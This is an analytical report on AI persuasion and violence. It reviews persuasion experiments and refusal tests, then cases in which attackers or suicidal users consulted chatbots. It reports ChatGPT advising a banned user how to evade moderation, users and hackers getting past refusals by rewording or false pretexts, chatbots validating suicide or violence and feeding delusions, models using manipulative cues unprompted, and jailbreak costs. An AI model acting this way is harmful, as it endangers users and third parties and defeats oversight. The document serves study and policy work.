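In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes an AI persuasive. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain each discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers randomly varied the models' instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to moral values, or provide facts and evidence. The most basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible.

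Instructing models to use facts worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Appeals to moral values did worse than the basic instruction. Tailoring the conversation to the individual, a common worry about AI persuasion, added less than 1 point. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

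This also reduced accuracy. Across all the models, 81% of claims were accurate. But when the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. One plausible explanation is that a model that has to produce many claims runs out of good ones. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, because telling another model to make things up led it to make more inaccurate claims but didn't make it more persuasive.

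The contest with the debaters supports the same conclusion. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants were also bad at noticing errors. Whether they felt their partner had lied had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were false (r = 0.05).

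None of this proves that the facts are what change people's minds, since slower and shorter replies differ in other ways too. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested this more directly in *Just the Facts* by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. Their first experiment involved 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and rated their confidence in it at about 82 out of 100 on average.

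| Instruction to the AI | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Argue against the theory with evidence | 10.9 |
| Inform the person, without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| Persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so informing people might be somewhat weaker or stronger than arguing openly. Informing people clearly affects their beliefs, though here the effect was welcome. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), a news report on separate election studies, describes a similar pattern, in which chatbots told not to use facts were far less persuasive.

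#### What this does to the distinction

Informing and persuading remain distinct even if an AI that is only trying to inform can change minds as much as one that is trying to persuade. The distinction is between effects, and giving people facts can have either effect. For example, a fact about a fire alarm makes the woman with the warehouse more capable, while a fact about a missing bank transfer may make the man with the brother want revenge.

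An oracle that only states facts can therefore persuade, even without rhetorical skill or an aim of its own, if its answer gives the reader a reason to act.

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), telling a model to argue for a side made it much more persuasive, but a model providing information in its usual way had no detectable effect on people's political positions. This may differ from what Costello and colleagues found because of which facts the models selected. Costello and colleagues told their AI only to inform, but it still supplied evidence against the participant's theory, whereas a model with no side to take may offer facts that point both ways. If so, much of the danger comes from one-sided facts, which a user can get without the developer's help, for example by repeatedly asking for signs that his brother is a thief.

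In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. Models allowed to lie could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, and truth had no consistent advantage. Telling a model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theory. This instruction is a useful defence against harm that depends on a false belief, but it would do little to protect the workshop if the brother really had taken the money.

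### Rational persuasion and manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide persuasion into two kinds by how the influence works. In rational persuasion, the aim is open and the person has room to think, so it succeeds only if the evidence holds up under their scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses that scrutiny. Deception, or deliberately causing a false belief, is a special case of manipulation.

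On this account, manipulation does a "process harm" even when it fails, because it disrespects a person's ability to decide for themselves. It does an "outcome harm" only if it works and the change is bad for the person targeted. This definition fits the case of a cheated investor better than that of an arsonist, whose victim is someone else. Akbulut and colleagues also leave aside the question of when rational persuasion does harm, which matters a great deal in the brother's case.

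The findings on facts also make the line between appealing to reason and bypassing it harder to apply. An AI that makes 37 checkable claims in a quarter of an hour may not use any recognizable trick, yet few readers could check them all. It is unclear whether this appeals to reason or bypasses it, particularly if some of the claims are wrong.

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, and gave an initial view from 0 to 100. They were then in one of three groups:

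- **Explicit steering.** They talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques.
- **Non-explicit steering.** They talked to the same model with a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. Its instructions told it not to deceive them or invent misinformation.
- **No AI.** They read cards that favoured one side.

Afterwards, everyone gave their view again and had chances to act on it, such as signing a petition or staking part of a bonus on their investment plan. The researchers had invented all the funds, supplements and charities, and they told participants this at the end.

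The study measured how often the model used manipulative techniques separately from whether it succeeded. In the policy conversations, an automatic grader looked for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of the model's replies under explicit steering, and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering, when nobody had asked the model to use them.

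More manipulation did not reliably bring more success. On policy, both versions of the AI outperformed the cards on three of the four measures, with no significant difference between the two versions. On investments, where the AI was most effective, the version with manipulative instructions had a clear advantage only in strengthening views people already leaned towards. Its clearest advantage was on health, where it reversed more people's preferences than the other version or the cards did. The version without those instructions strengthened existing health preferences less than the cards did.

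Individual techniques had mixed results too. People changed their beliefs less often in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those where it maligned some other group. These are only correlations, and an AI might appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting. Still, counting manipulative phrases is a poor way to estimate how much a system changes people's beliefs.

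Results in India also differed from those in Britain and the United States on most measures. A finding about political opinions in Britain may not hold for the same topic in other countries, let alone for violence.

### Whether models agree to argue for harm

A model that refuses to argue for violence can't persuade anyone of it, however skilled it is. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) tested how often models refuse. The researchers, several of them from the research organization FAR.AI, asked one model to persuade a second, which played a user. A third model judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade. The 600 topics ranged from whether cake is better than pie to whether the user should abduct people for ransom.

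Many models readily argued for harmful acts. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to recruit the simulated user to ISIS, and GPT-4o-mini argued for using a wrench to attack strangers in a crowd. GPT-4o refused on only 10% to 40% of the plainly harmful topics, and almost never refused after the researchers trained it further to remove its safeguards. Even Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, tried to persuade the user in about 30% of cases on the most ethically fraught topics.

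Those models are now old, and how often models comply with such requests can change quickly. After the researchers informed Google, a newer version of Gemini 2.5 agreed to argue for the extreme topics at a rate more than 50 percentage points lower. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories.

A model's willingness to attempt persuasion also does not show that it would succeed. The target was another model, whose replies are a poor guide to how a person would react, and a fluent case for joining ISIS may persuade nobody. Kowal and colleagues chose to measure attempts partly for this reason. They argue that an attempt that seems to fail in a test could still influence vulnerable people the test did not include, and that even a low success rate matters when the act is a serious crime.

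These tests also provide little evidence about how often a chatbot encourages violence unprompted, because the researchers asked for the persuasive text. They acted as a recruiter who already intends harm might. A model that complies makes such a recruiter more capable, and its text may then persuade the recruit. To measure unprompted encouragement, researchers would have to leave out the request.

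### From opinions to violence

None of these experiments tested whether an AI can persuade an unwilling person to commit violence. They do show that text can change some firmly held views, since AI weakened firm beliefs in conspiracy theories and won over nearly half of a policy's opponents. But an attacker risks prison or death, unlike someone who tells a researcher that they now support a policy. Most people also have strong moral objections to violence that they don't have to a change in tax policy.

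Even in politics, a change of opinion doesn't reliably predict action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports earlier trials in which AI got people to sign petitions and donate. But the AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour could be uncorrelated, and fact-heavy conversations were less effective at producing action. The donation experiment therefore used a different strategy, in which the AI focused on what each gift would achieve.

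Some writers doubt that the experimental results carry over to ordinary life. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and finds no evidence of them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also expects real-world influence to be harder than the experiments suggest. This argument is reasonable for elections, where persuasion has to sway many people to matter. It is weaker for violence, because a handful of converts could do great harm without showing up in opinion polls.

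A small average effect can still mean a large change among the few people closest to acting. Suppose, for illustration, that willingness to commit some act follows a bell curve, and that only the top one in a million people are willing enough to do it. If text pushed everyone towards the act by 0.034 standard deviations, the covert effect in the eight-week experiment, the number of willing people would rise by about 18%. A push of 0.36, the effect of one open conversation, would multiply that number by about 5.6, from ten to about 56 among 10 million readers.

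Nobody knows whether willingness to do violence has this shape, and a shift in views on economic policy doesn't measure a shift towards killing. People at the extreme may also react quite differently from everyone else. The example shows only that a small average effect does not guarantee a small effect on w.

Ordinary trials are also far too small to measure w directly. If a trial exposed 10,000 people to arguments for violence and none of them became violent, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000, which would mean 3,000 people among 10 million readers. A trial would need about 24 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in w from one in a million to two in a million.

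Researchers could not ethically run a trial, even a small one, of whether AI text persuades people to kill. Hong and colleagues could replace a dangerous virus with a harmless one because the two require similar skills, but a real decision to kill has no harmless substitute. If participants only said they had become willing to kill, researchers could not tell whether they meant it. If they did mean it, the trial would have endangered people who had never agreed to take part.

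Akbulut and colleagues accept this limit. They used small stakes and invented products because they hold that researchers can't defend causing real harm in an experiment. Explaining the deception afterwards might undo some of the damage, and in the conspiracy experiments, later corrections did reverse the rise in belief on average. But in an experiment on violence, failing to correct even one participant could be unacceptable. Evidence on actual violence therefore has to come from cases in which chatbots encouraged people who later did harm, and those cases have no control group.

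## Attacks, deaths and crimes in which a chatbot was consulted

Several people who carried out attacks or killed themselves had consulted a chatbot first, and some of their conversations have become public. These conversations show what people who intended harm asked for, which no trial with volunteers can, but they leave unknown what those people would have done without the chatbot.

The cases differ in whether the person already had the goal, what kind of help the chatbot gave, whether that help was easy to find elsewhere, and whether the chatbot also encouraged the person. Much of the evidence on these points comes from lawsuits, in which each side picks the excerpts that suit it.

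### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee and wounded at least five others. Prosecutors have charged Phoenix Ikner, then a 20-year-old student there, with two murders and seven attempted murders. He has pleaded not guilty, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, and prosecutors intend to seek the death penalty. WTXL's *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing* gives 8 June 2027 as the start of his trial.

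A local television station, WCTV, obtained Ikner's ChatGPT conversations from a state attorney's office. According to a summary of the station's findings in Mother Jones (2026), he asked when the student union was busiest and what happens to school shooters in court. About three minutes before the shooting began, he asked how to operate a shotgun. ChatGPT explained, and offered to adapt its answer if his shotgun was a different model.

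Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the attack, sued OpenAI in May 2026. Her complaint, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), alleges that ChatGPT identified guns from photographs Ikner uploaded and told him how to use them. It also alleges that Ikner and ChatGPT discussed ammunition, the lethality of gunshot wounds, and what kinds of shooting attract national news coverage.

The complaint alleges both that Ikner planned the attack himself to get national attention and that months of friendly conversation "emboldened" him to settle on a plan. Both could be true if he began with a vague wish that became firmer over time. But if Ikner was the gunman, he had surely decided to attack by the time he asked about the shotgun, so that answer didn't give him the goal.

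Joshi's lawyers also claim that ChatGPT encouraged Ikner. They say it flattered him, helped with his homework, gave him dating advice and helped convince him that violence can be necessary to bring about change. But the replies they quote at length are factual in tone, and none urges him to attack anyone. The lawyers also acknowledge that ChatGPT advised him to see a therapist and twice gave him details of a suicide hotline. Their claim of encouragement depends mostly on how constant friendliness may have affected a lonely young man, which is hard to judge from a transcript.

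OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that ChatGPT gave factual answers that people could find "broadly across public sources on the internet" and didn't encourage anything illegal or harmful. Brown agrees in *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting*, a column for the magazine Reason, and points out that curious, frightened or studious people ask all of these questions. Brown thinks it silly to suppose that Ikner couldn't have carried out the shooting without the answers.

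That is probably right about whether the attack would have happened, but the answers may still have made it worse, because knowing when a building is full can affect how many people an attacker reaches. He might well have found that through a search engine too. The instructions tailored to his own photographs are more likely to have been hard to get elsewhere, although owners' manuals and videos cover common guns.

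By the complaint's own account, the shotgun failed to fire and Ikner went back to his car for a handgun. The answer about the shotgun that he got three minutes before the attack may therefore have contributed nothing to the deaths. ChatGPT had allegedly explained the handgun too, but earlier, when he had more time to find the information elsewhere.

Brown also doubts that ChatGPT could have linked questions from separate conversations. The complaint offers some evidence that it could. It alleges that a few days before the shooting, ChatGPT said it remembered that Ikner had recently become a Christian. But remembering one fact about a user is very different from recognizing a plan, and most of Ikner's hundreds of chats seem to have been unrelated to any plan.

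#### The lawsuits so far

OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the claims. Its September 2026 motion argued that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October, when there were three suits, the company added that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't legally a product (Field 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Joshi answered that the First Amendment can't protect the company either (Capriel 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

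The plaintiffs then amended their complaints. On 25 November, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss the new versions too. The dispute is therefore still about whether the claims can go ahead, and no trial has tested the allegations.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation in April 2026 and sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. The complaint, *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), alleges that mass shooters "have been aided and abetted" while vulnerable people "have been encouraged into suicide". It thus describes assistance in the shootings and influence in the suicides, but the Florida Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), says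 that the product "facilitates and encourages" both self-harm and violence.

In September, Uthmeier asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. OpenAI had earlier responded to the criminal investigation by saying that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime", as quoted in Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*.

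Ikner's lawyers also want the evidence, and in October they asked prosecutors for everything gathered in the investigations of OpenAI, including anything that might help him on guilt or punishment. Proof that a chatbot influenced him might help them argue for a lighter sentence. So he and the victims' families could both gain from showing that ChatGPT encouraged him, while OpenAI gains from showing that the chatbot only supplied facts.

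### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school before killing herself. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* reports that 27 people were injured.

OpenAI's automated review system had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, in June 2025, because she had described scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees suggested reporting her to the police, according to McHugh. The company's leaders decided that the account did not show a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm, so they banned it without telling anyone outside the company.

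OpenAI has confirmed the outline of these events. The company told 1130 NewsRadio that it had considered referring the case to the police but decided against it (*Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*). Canadian police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them only after the attack (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, Vancouver Sun, 2026).

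OpenAI said it must weigh the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause. It has since loosened its criteria, which no longer require a user to have mentioned a target, a method and a time. It told the Canadian government that it would now report an account like hers. Altman apologized to the town in April, according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*.

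It is hard to know whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. The police had already been to Van Rootselaar's home in 2023, after she started a fire while on hallucinogenic mushrooms. They had also once confiscated guns from the house and later returned them, though she used different guns in the attack. Hospitals had held her against her will. A report would have added an unusually specific warning to several earlier ones.

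#### The second account

After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026) describes the account's contents, based on chat records and three sources who knew about them.

Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT about the ban and said her scenario hadn't been real. ChatGPT explained why the system had flagged her and advised her how to avoid being flagged again. Over the next eight months she discussed firearms and homemade explosives, and shortly before the attack she asked about the timing of earlier school shootings. ChatGPT sometimes refused at first, but she got past refusals by repeating or rewording her requests.

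Much of the information about weapons may have been available elsewhere, but the advice on avoiding detection concerned the chatbot itself. It made every later request to the chatbot more likely to succeed, whatever its subject.

ChatGPT also wrote stories for her. In one, an 18-year-old livestreamed a mass shooting and became an online "legend", and in another the killer was called "Jess". Fame often motivates mass shooters, and in these stories it went to a character who was her age or shared her name. Writing violent fiction on request is not the same as telling someone to kill, and novelists ask for such scenes too.

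CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026) reports a second investigation's finding that the shooter had made an ammunition device with a 3D printer and put the name "Jess" on it. ChatGPT called it "super cute" and later advised her on making it work better. The advice informed her, but the compliment looks like reinforcement for someone who had spent months imagining a massacre, even if ChatGPT would have said something similar about a harmless object.

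It isn't clear where her goal of mass killing came from. She was discussing an attack on a shopping mall by June 2025, so she had the idea before almost everything on the second account. No public evidence shows whether she also had it before she first used ChatGPT. She had a history of suicidal thoughts and had spent a lot of time with violent and extremist material online, so the idea probably had other sources.

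#### What the chat logs will show

Victims and their families have filed more than three dozen lawsuits in California, and the government of British Columbia has also sued. The families allege that the chatbot worsened the attacker's fixation on violence and helped drive her to attack. OpenAI denies this.

On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected most of OpenAI's attempt to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat logs secret, and they are due to become public on 8 December. Her order did not decide who was to blame. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she allowed narrow redactions requested by the plaintiffs, including of tactical advice and guidance on making weapons.

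The redactions are sensible, but because of them outsiders will be able to read most of the passages that might have encouraged Van Rootselaar and few of the ones that might have made her more capable. Anyone who judges the case from the released logs may conclude that encouragement mattered more, partly because they can see more of the evidence for it.

### Las Vegas and a school in Finland

In January 2025, a suicidal military veteran blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in front of the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. Mother Jones reports that he used ChatGPT for feedback on explosives and on evading surveillance. These questions suggest he already had a plan, and nothing in the account indicates that ChatGPT gave him the idea or approved of it.

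OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given him information already public on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities. The first claim concerns uplift and may be right, but a published page can't give someone feedback on his own plan. The warnings are relevant only to whether ChatGPT encouraged him. Like a disclaimer on a terrorist publication, they may deter someone who is still unsure, but they don't make the answer less useful to someone who has decided.

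In May 2025, a teenage boy in Finland stabbed three 14-year-old girls at his school. According to court documents reported by CNN, he had used ChatGPT for nearly four months and made hundreds of queries about tactics, hiding evidence and earlier mass killings. A knife attack needs little technical knowledge, so it's doubtful that the answers raised his chance of success much.

The boy may also have kept his own intention alive by returning to the subject hundreds of times, and a chatbot that answers each time makes that easier. The public summary of the court documents doesn't mention encouragement, but the summary is short and may have left it out.

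### When information itself strengthens the intention

Threat assessors are less inclined than lawyers to separate help from encouragement. Mother Jones interviewed five leading practitioners in the United States and Canada, most of them anonymously. One, who has psychiatric expertise, had recently seen about half a dozen cases involving chatbots. He described the people in these cases as insecure and said technical information gave them "a feeling of power, of getting away with something", which he called "intoxicating and reinforcing".

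If this is right, an answer can reinforce a goal without expressing approval. A man who has daydreamed about an attack and now knows how to carry it out may start to see himself as someone who could do it. This differs from the earlier suggestion that people try more often when they expect to succeed, because he may enjoy the knowledge for its own sake and come back for more, whatever he thinks of his chances.

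Andrea Ringrose, a threat assessor in Vancouver, calls the pattern "facilitated fixation". She says vulnerable people look for validation and can now put together a plan in minutes that they couldn't have assembled themselves. Her claim concerns both w and p. She sees such people directly, but only those who have already alarmed somebody enough to reach a threat assessor. Another practitioner cautioned that single cases don't prove that the technology can cause violence on its own.

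A small test by the magazine's reporter shows how a chatbot's ordinary politeness can convey approval. In March 2026, the reporter asked ChatGPT how to keep a rifle reliable, without giving a reason, and got a detailed list. In April, the reporter asked again and added a remark that might have worried a human listener. ChatGPT gave another list and cheerfully reassured the reporter that the gun would hold up. Such reassurance is normal in a product built to be pleasant, and nearly everyone who reads it is harmless.

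### Cases in which encouragement is central

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, who was 19, climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Guards arrested him before he reached her. He pleaded guilty, and in October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years in custody. He had exchanged thousands of messages, many of them romantic, with a Replika chatbot he called Sarai. When he told it he was an assassin, it said it was impressed, and it assured him he could succeed.

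Chail already had his goal when he created Sarai, only weeks before the break-in. He had previously tried to join the Ministry of Defence Police and the Grenadier Guards in the hope of getting close to the royal family. The messages read out in court contained approval and affection but little practical help. This is the clearest example of reinforcing among these cases, and one of the best established, because the messages came out in a criminal case that ended in a conviction. Nobody can establish whether he would have stayed at home if Sarai had responded with horror.

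Adam Raine's case involves both reinforcement and information. Raine, a 16-year-old American who struggled privately with depression, confided in ChatGPT and later killed himself. His parents are suing OpenAI. McHugh writes that ChatGPT at first encouraged him to seek support but eventually stopped. According to the messages his parents found, it later gave him feedback on a suicide method and offered to improve it.

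The most important exchange for judging what the chatbot did is the one in which Raine wrote that he wanted to leave a sign where his parents might see it and stop him, and ChatGPT told him not to. A person who hopes that someone will intervene has not made up his mind. The reply worked against the part of him that wanted to live, which is the most dangerous form of reinforcing. It may also have made his death more likely by removing a chance of rescue, so it would count towards p as well as w.

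The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, says the chatbot pushed users into things "that they would not have otherwise done" by validating and intensifying what they said. OpenAI denied responsibility in a November 2025 court filing, arguing that Raine had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had repeatedly urged him to seek help. Both sides could have their facts right, since a chatbot can encourage someone who already had suicidal thoughts.

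In other suicides, the reported messages contain encouragement but no instructions. WSOC-TV's *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* describes two that a group of American prosecutors cited in letters to AI companies in December 2026. A 14-year-old in Florida told a Character.AI chatbot that he wasn't sure his plan would work, and the chatbot replied that this was no reason not to go through with it. ChatGPT told a 23-year-old man in Texas that he wasn't rushing, he was "just ready". In their letters, the prosecutors treat giving tactical advice and validating harmful impulses as separate problems.

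#### Beliefs that supply a motive

In August 2025, a man in Connecticut killed his 83-year-old mother and then himself. A lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT fuelled his paranoid beliefs, including that she had tried to poison him, and called the supposed poisoning attempt a "betrayal". According to Mother Jones, this appears to be the first lawsuit to claim that ChatGPT encouraged a murder.

The family alleges that ChatGPT strengthened the man's false belief in the poisoning, and that this gave him a reason to kill her without anyone having to recommend it. The case is hard to classify because he already held the belief, but if he had no thought of violence until he felt sure of the poisoning, then strengthening the belief changed his goals, which counts as persuasion. The case resembles the invented quarrel between the brothers, except that this man was severely disturbed.

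In a similar suit against Google, a Florida man's family alleges that the company's chatbot, Gemini, exploited his attachment to it and sent him on delusional missions, one of which took him, armed, to the area around Miami International Airport. The family says Gemini then encouraged his suicide. Google responded that its safeguards generally perform well but that AI models aren't perfect. If the missions came from Gemini, as alleged, this case is a stronger example of persuasion than any of the others.

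A lawsuit reported in November 2026 alleges that ChatGPT first persuaded a user and then informed her. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, the suit claims that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a North Carolina woman who believed her husband mistreated her and would make sure she got nothing in a divorce. It then allegedly drew up a "personalized plan" to help her murder him and get away with it.

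If that happened as alleged, the case belongs to the combination that the formula counts separately, in which a reader becomes newly willing and also gets help. A good library has much of what a murderer might want to know, but it doesn't first convince a reader that her husband deserves to die. The plaintiff still needs to prove that the chatbot convinced the user and then helped her, and the defence will presumably ask what she believed before she opened the app.

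Other users found justification for what they were already doing. In March 2026, a man in Pittsburgh pleaded guilty to stalking and threatening 11 women. According to court documents, he treated ChatGPT as his therapist and closest friend, and used it to justify his views. How much the conversations contributed to the threats has not been established.

### The cases side by side

The table classifies each case by the effect its evidence best supports. "Alleged" marks classifications that depend on claims in a lawsuit, and "reported" marks those that depend on journalists' accounts of chat records.

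| Case | Did the goal come first? | Kind of help | Available elsewhere? | Encouragement | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida State University, 2025 | Before the last questions; earlier unclear | Guns, busy times, news coverage, legal consequences | Mostly | Alleged; denied | Informing; reinforcing alleged |
| Tumbler Ridge, 2026 | Before the second account; earlier unclear | Weapons, past attacks, avoiding moderation | Partly | Reported; suits allege more | Informing and reinforcing, reported |
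| Las Vegas, 2025 | Apparently | Explosives, surveillance | Yes, according to OpenAI | None reported; OpenAI cites warnings | Informing |
| Finland, 2025 | Unclear | Tactics, hiding evidence, past attacks | Probably | None reported | Informing |
| Chail, 2021 | Yes | Very little | Not relevant | Yes, shown in court | Reinforcing |
| Raine | Disputed | Feedback on a method | Partly | Alleged | Reinforcing and informing, alleged |
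| Connecticut, 2025 | Unclear | None reported | Not relevant | Alleged | Persuading, alleged |
| Gemini user in Florida | No, according to the suit | Unclear | Unclear | Alleged | Persuading, alleged |
| North Carolina, reported 2026 | No, according to the suit | A plan for murder | Unclear | Alleged | Persuading, then informing, alleged |

The attacks on strangers and schoolmates are mostly cases of informing, with some reinforcing, while the cases of persuading involve delusions and people close to the user. This fits the experiments in one respect, since text can strengthen a belief, and a false belief about a relative can be reason enough for violence. Few beliefs that a chatbot might plausibly instil would give someone reason to shoot strangers. There are nine cases, most of them disputed, so this is only a pattern to look for in future cases.

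### What developers' abuse reports add

AI companies publish reports about accounts they have banned. The users in these reports are a different group, mostly fraudsters, hackers and state-backed groups, and they nearly always had their goal before they turned to the AI. Some of the best-known cases involve agents that carry out attacks themselves, but the 2025 reports also contain many examples of criminals who wanted answers, text or code and did the rest themselves.

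OpenAI concluded in an October 2025 report that malicious users mostly added AI to methods they already had. They worked faster, but OpenAI saw no sign that its models had given them new offensive abilities. Scam operations used ChatGPT to translate and write messages. When the models refused to write plainly malicious programs for some Russian-speaking hackers, the hackers asked for harmless-looking pieces of code instead and probably put them together afterwards.

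Faster work is volume uplift. The biology trials looked instead for people who could now do things they couldn't do before.

Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 described a seller of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, who seemed unable to build the more difficult parts without Claude, the company's chatbot. It also described North Korean workers who could barely program and used Claude to get and keep remote technical jobs at Western companies, with their wages going to the regime. If Anthropic judged these people's abilities correctly, the help was close to indispensable. But it had to infer those abilities from the conversations, and may have underestimated them, since people also ask chatbots to do things they could do themselves.

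The same report described a service that used Claude to write emotionally skilful messages for romance scammers. Like the fraudster's email, these messages informed the scammer and persuaded the victim.

Google's November 2025 report describes how people who already intend harm disguise their purpose. Gemini refused to help a hacker linked to China, who then claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition and got help. A group linked to Iran posed as students. In each case the technical question was much the same as one an honest person might ask, which makes such requests hard to tell from honest ones.

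These reports are not a good guide to the models of late 2026, which are far more capable than the ones they cover. They also contain little about encouragement, because security teams look for accounts that break rules and write up what those users did with the answers. A user whose anger grew over several weeks of sympathetic conversation might not break a rule until the end.

### Why neither source gives a rate

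Lawyers and reporters start from a harm and work backwards to the chat logs. This may make chatbots look more dangerous than they are, because so many people use them. Mother Jones reports that ChatGPT has more than 800 million users. At the low end of the American homicide rate, that many people would commit some 40,000 killings a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. At a tenth of that rate, they would still commit 4,000. Some of the killers would have asked ChatGPT about weapons, just as some would have used a search engine.

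Relying on public cases can also make the danger look smaller than it is. Investigators don't search every attacker's conversations, and families may not know that there were any. When police don't solve an attack, they have no chat logs to examine. On the other hand, public cases can't show how often chatbots talk people out of attacks, because those conversations lead to no crime or lawsuit.

McHugh cites a public database that lists 19 deaths connected to AI in 2025 and the first seven months of 2026. The shootings in Florida and Tumbler Ridge killed ten people, not counting the Tumbler Ridge shooter, so the total depends heavily on which events the database counts as connected to AI. The total also doesn't show how many of the people who died would have lived if the chatbot had refused to answer.

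Abuse reports cover only the misuse a company noticed. A hundred banned accounts could be nearly all of the 110 that misused a product, or 1% of 10,000. An increase from one year to the next might mean more misuse or better detection. OpenAI's October 2025 report estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to commit them. This estimate has the same weakness, because scammers have a reason to hide what they are doing, unlike people checking a suspicious message.

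OpenAI missed Van Rootselaar's second account. She went on using ChatGPT for eight months after the company banned her, even though its staff had argued about her at length. Users with workplace accounts are even harder to detect. More than 9 million people have ChatGPT through their employers, on plans that largely keep their conversations from OpenAI, and an industry source told Mother Jones that there was probably "no visibility" into violent thinking on such accounts. Most of the half-dozen threat cases that the psychiatric expert described involved a risk of workplace violence.

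## How safeguards fare against informing and against persuading

After OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account, she opened another. Someone who already intends harm wants to get around safeguards and can keep trying. But most people whom a chatbot might talk into something harmful don't want to be manipulated, so if a safeguard shows them the manipulation, they will try to resist it.

Warnings, labels identifying AI-written text, and training that makes a model more honest all depend on that help. They might give the man with the brother a reason to check whether the money really went missing. They would not stop the woman with the warehouse, who can ignore a warning and would find an honest answer about the alarm more useful than a dishonest one.

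Some readers are harder to classify. A person with a delusion, or one who comes back every evening for approval, may resent a chatbot that stops agreeing. Some people who intend harm are so half-hearted about it that a small obstacle deters them.

### Refusals and the price of getting past them

The simplest safeguard against informing is to train a model to decline. Developers fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples) until it turns down requests such as those for help with weapons. This stops people who ask once and give up. But the knowledge stays in the model, and a jailbreak, a way of writing prompts that gets past the safeguards, can bring it out. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a January 2026 paper discussed below, warns that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it.

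In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI (2026) estimated what a jailbreak costs. It built a toolkit that automatically recombines known techniques, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models with all their safeguards in place. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or hacking.

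Researchers spent $58 to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain they tested. They also broke Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with their toolkit would cost more than $14,000.

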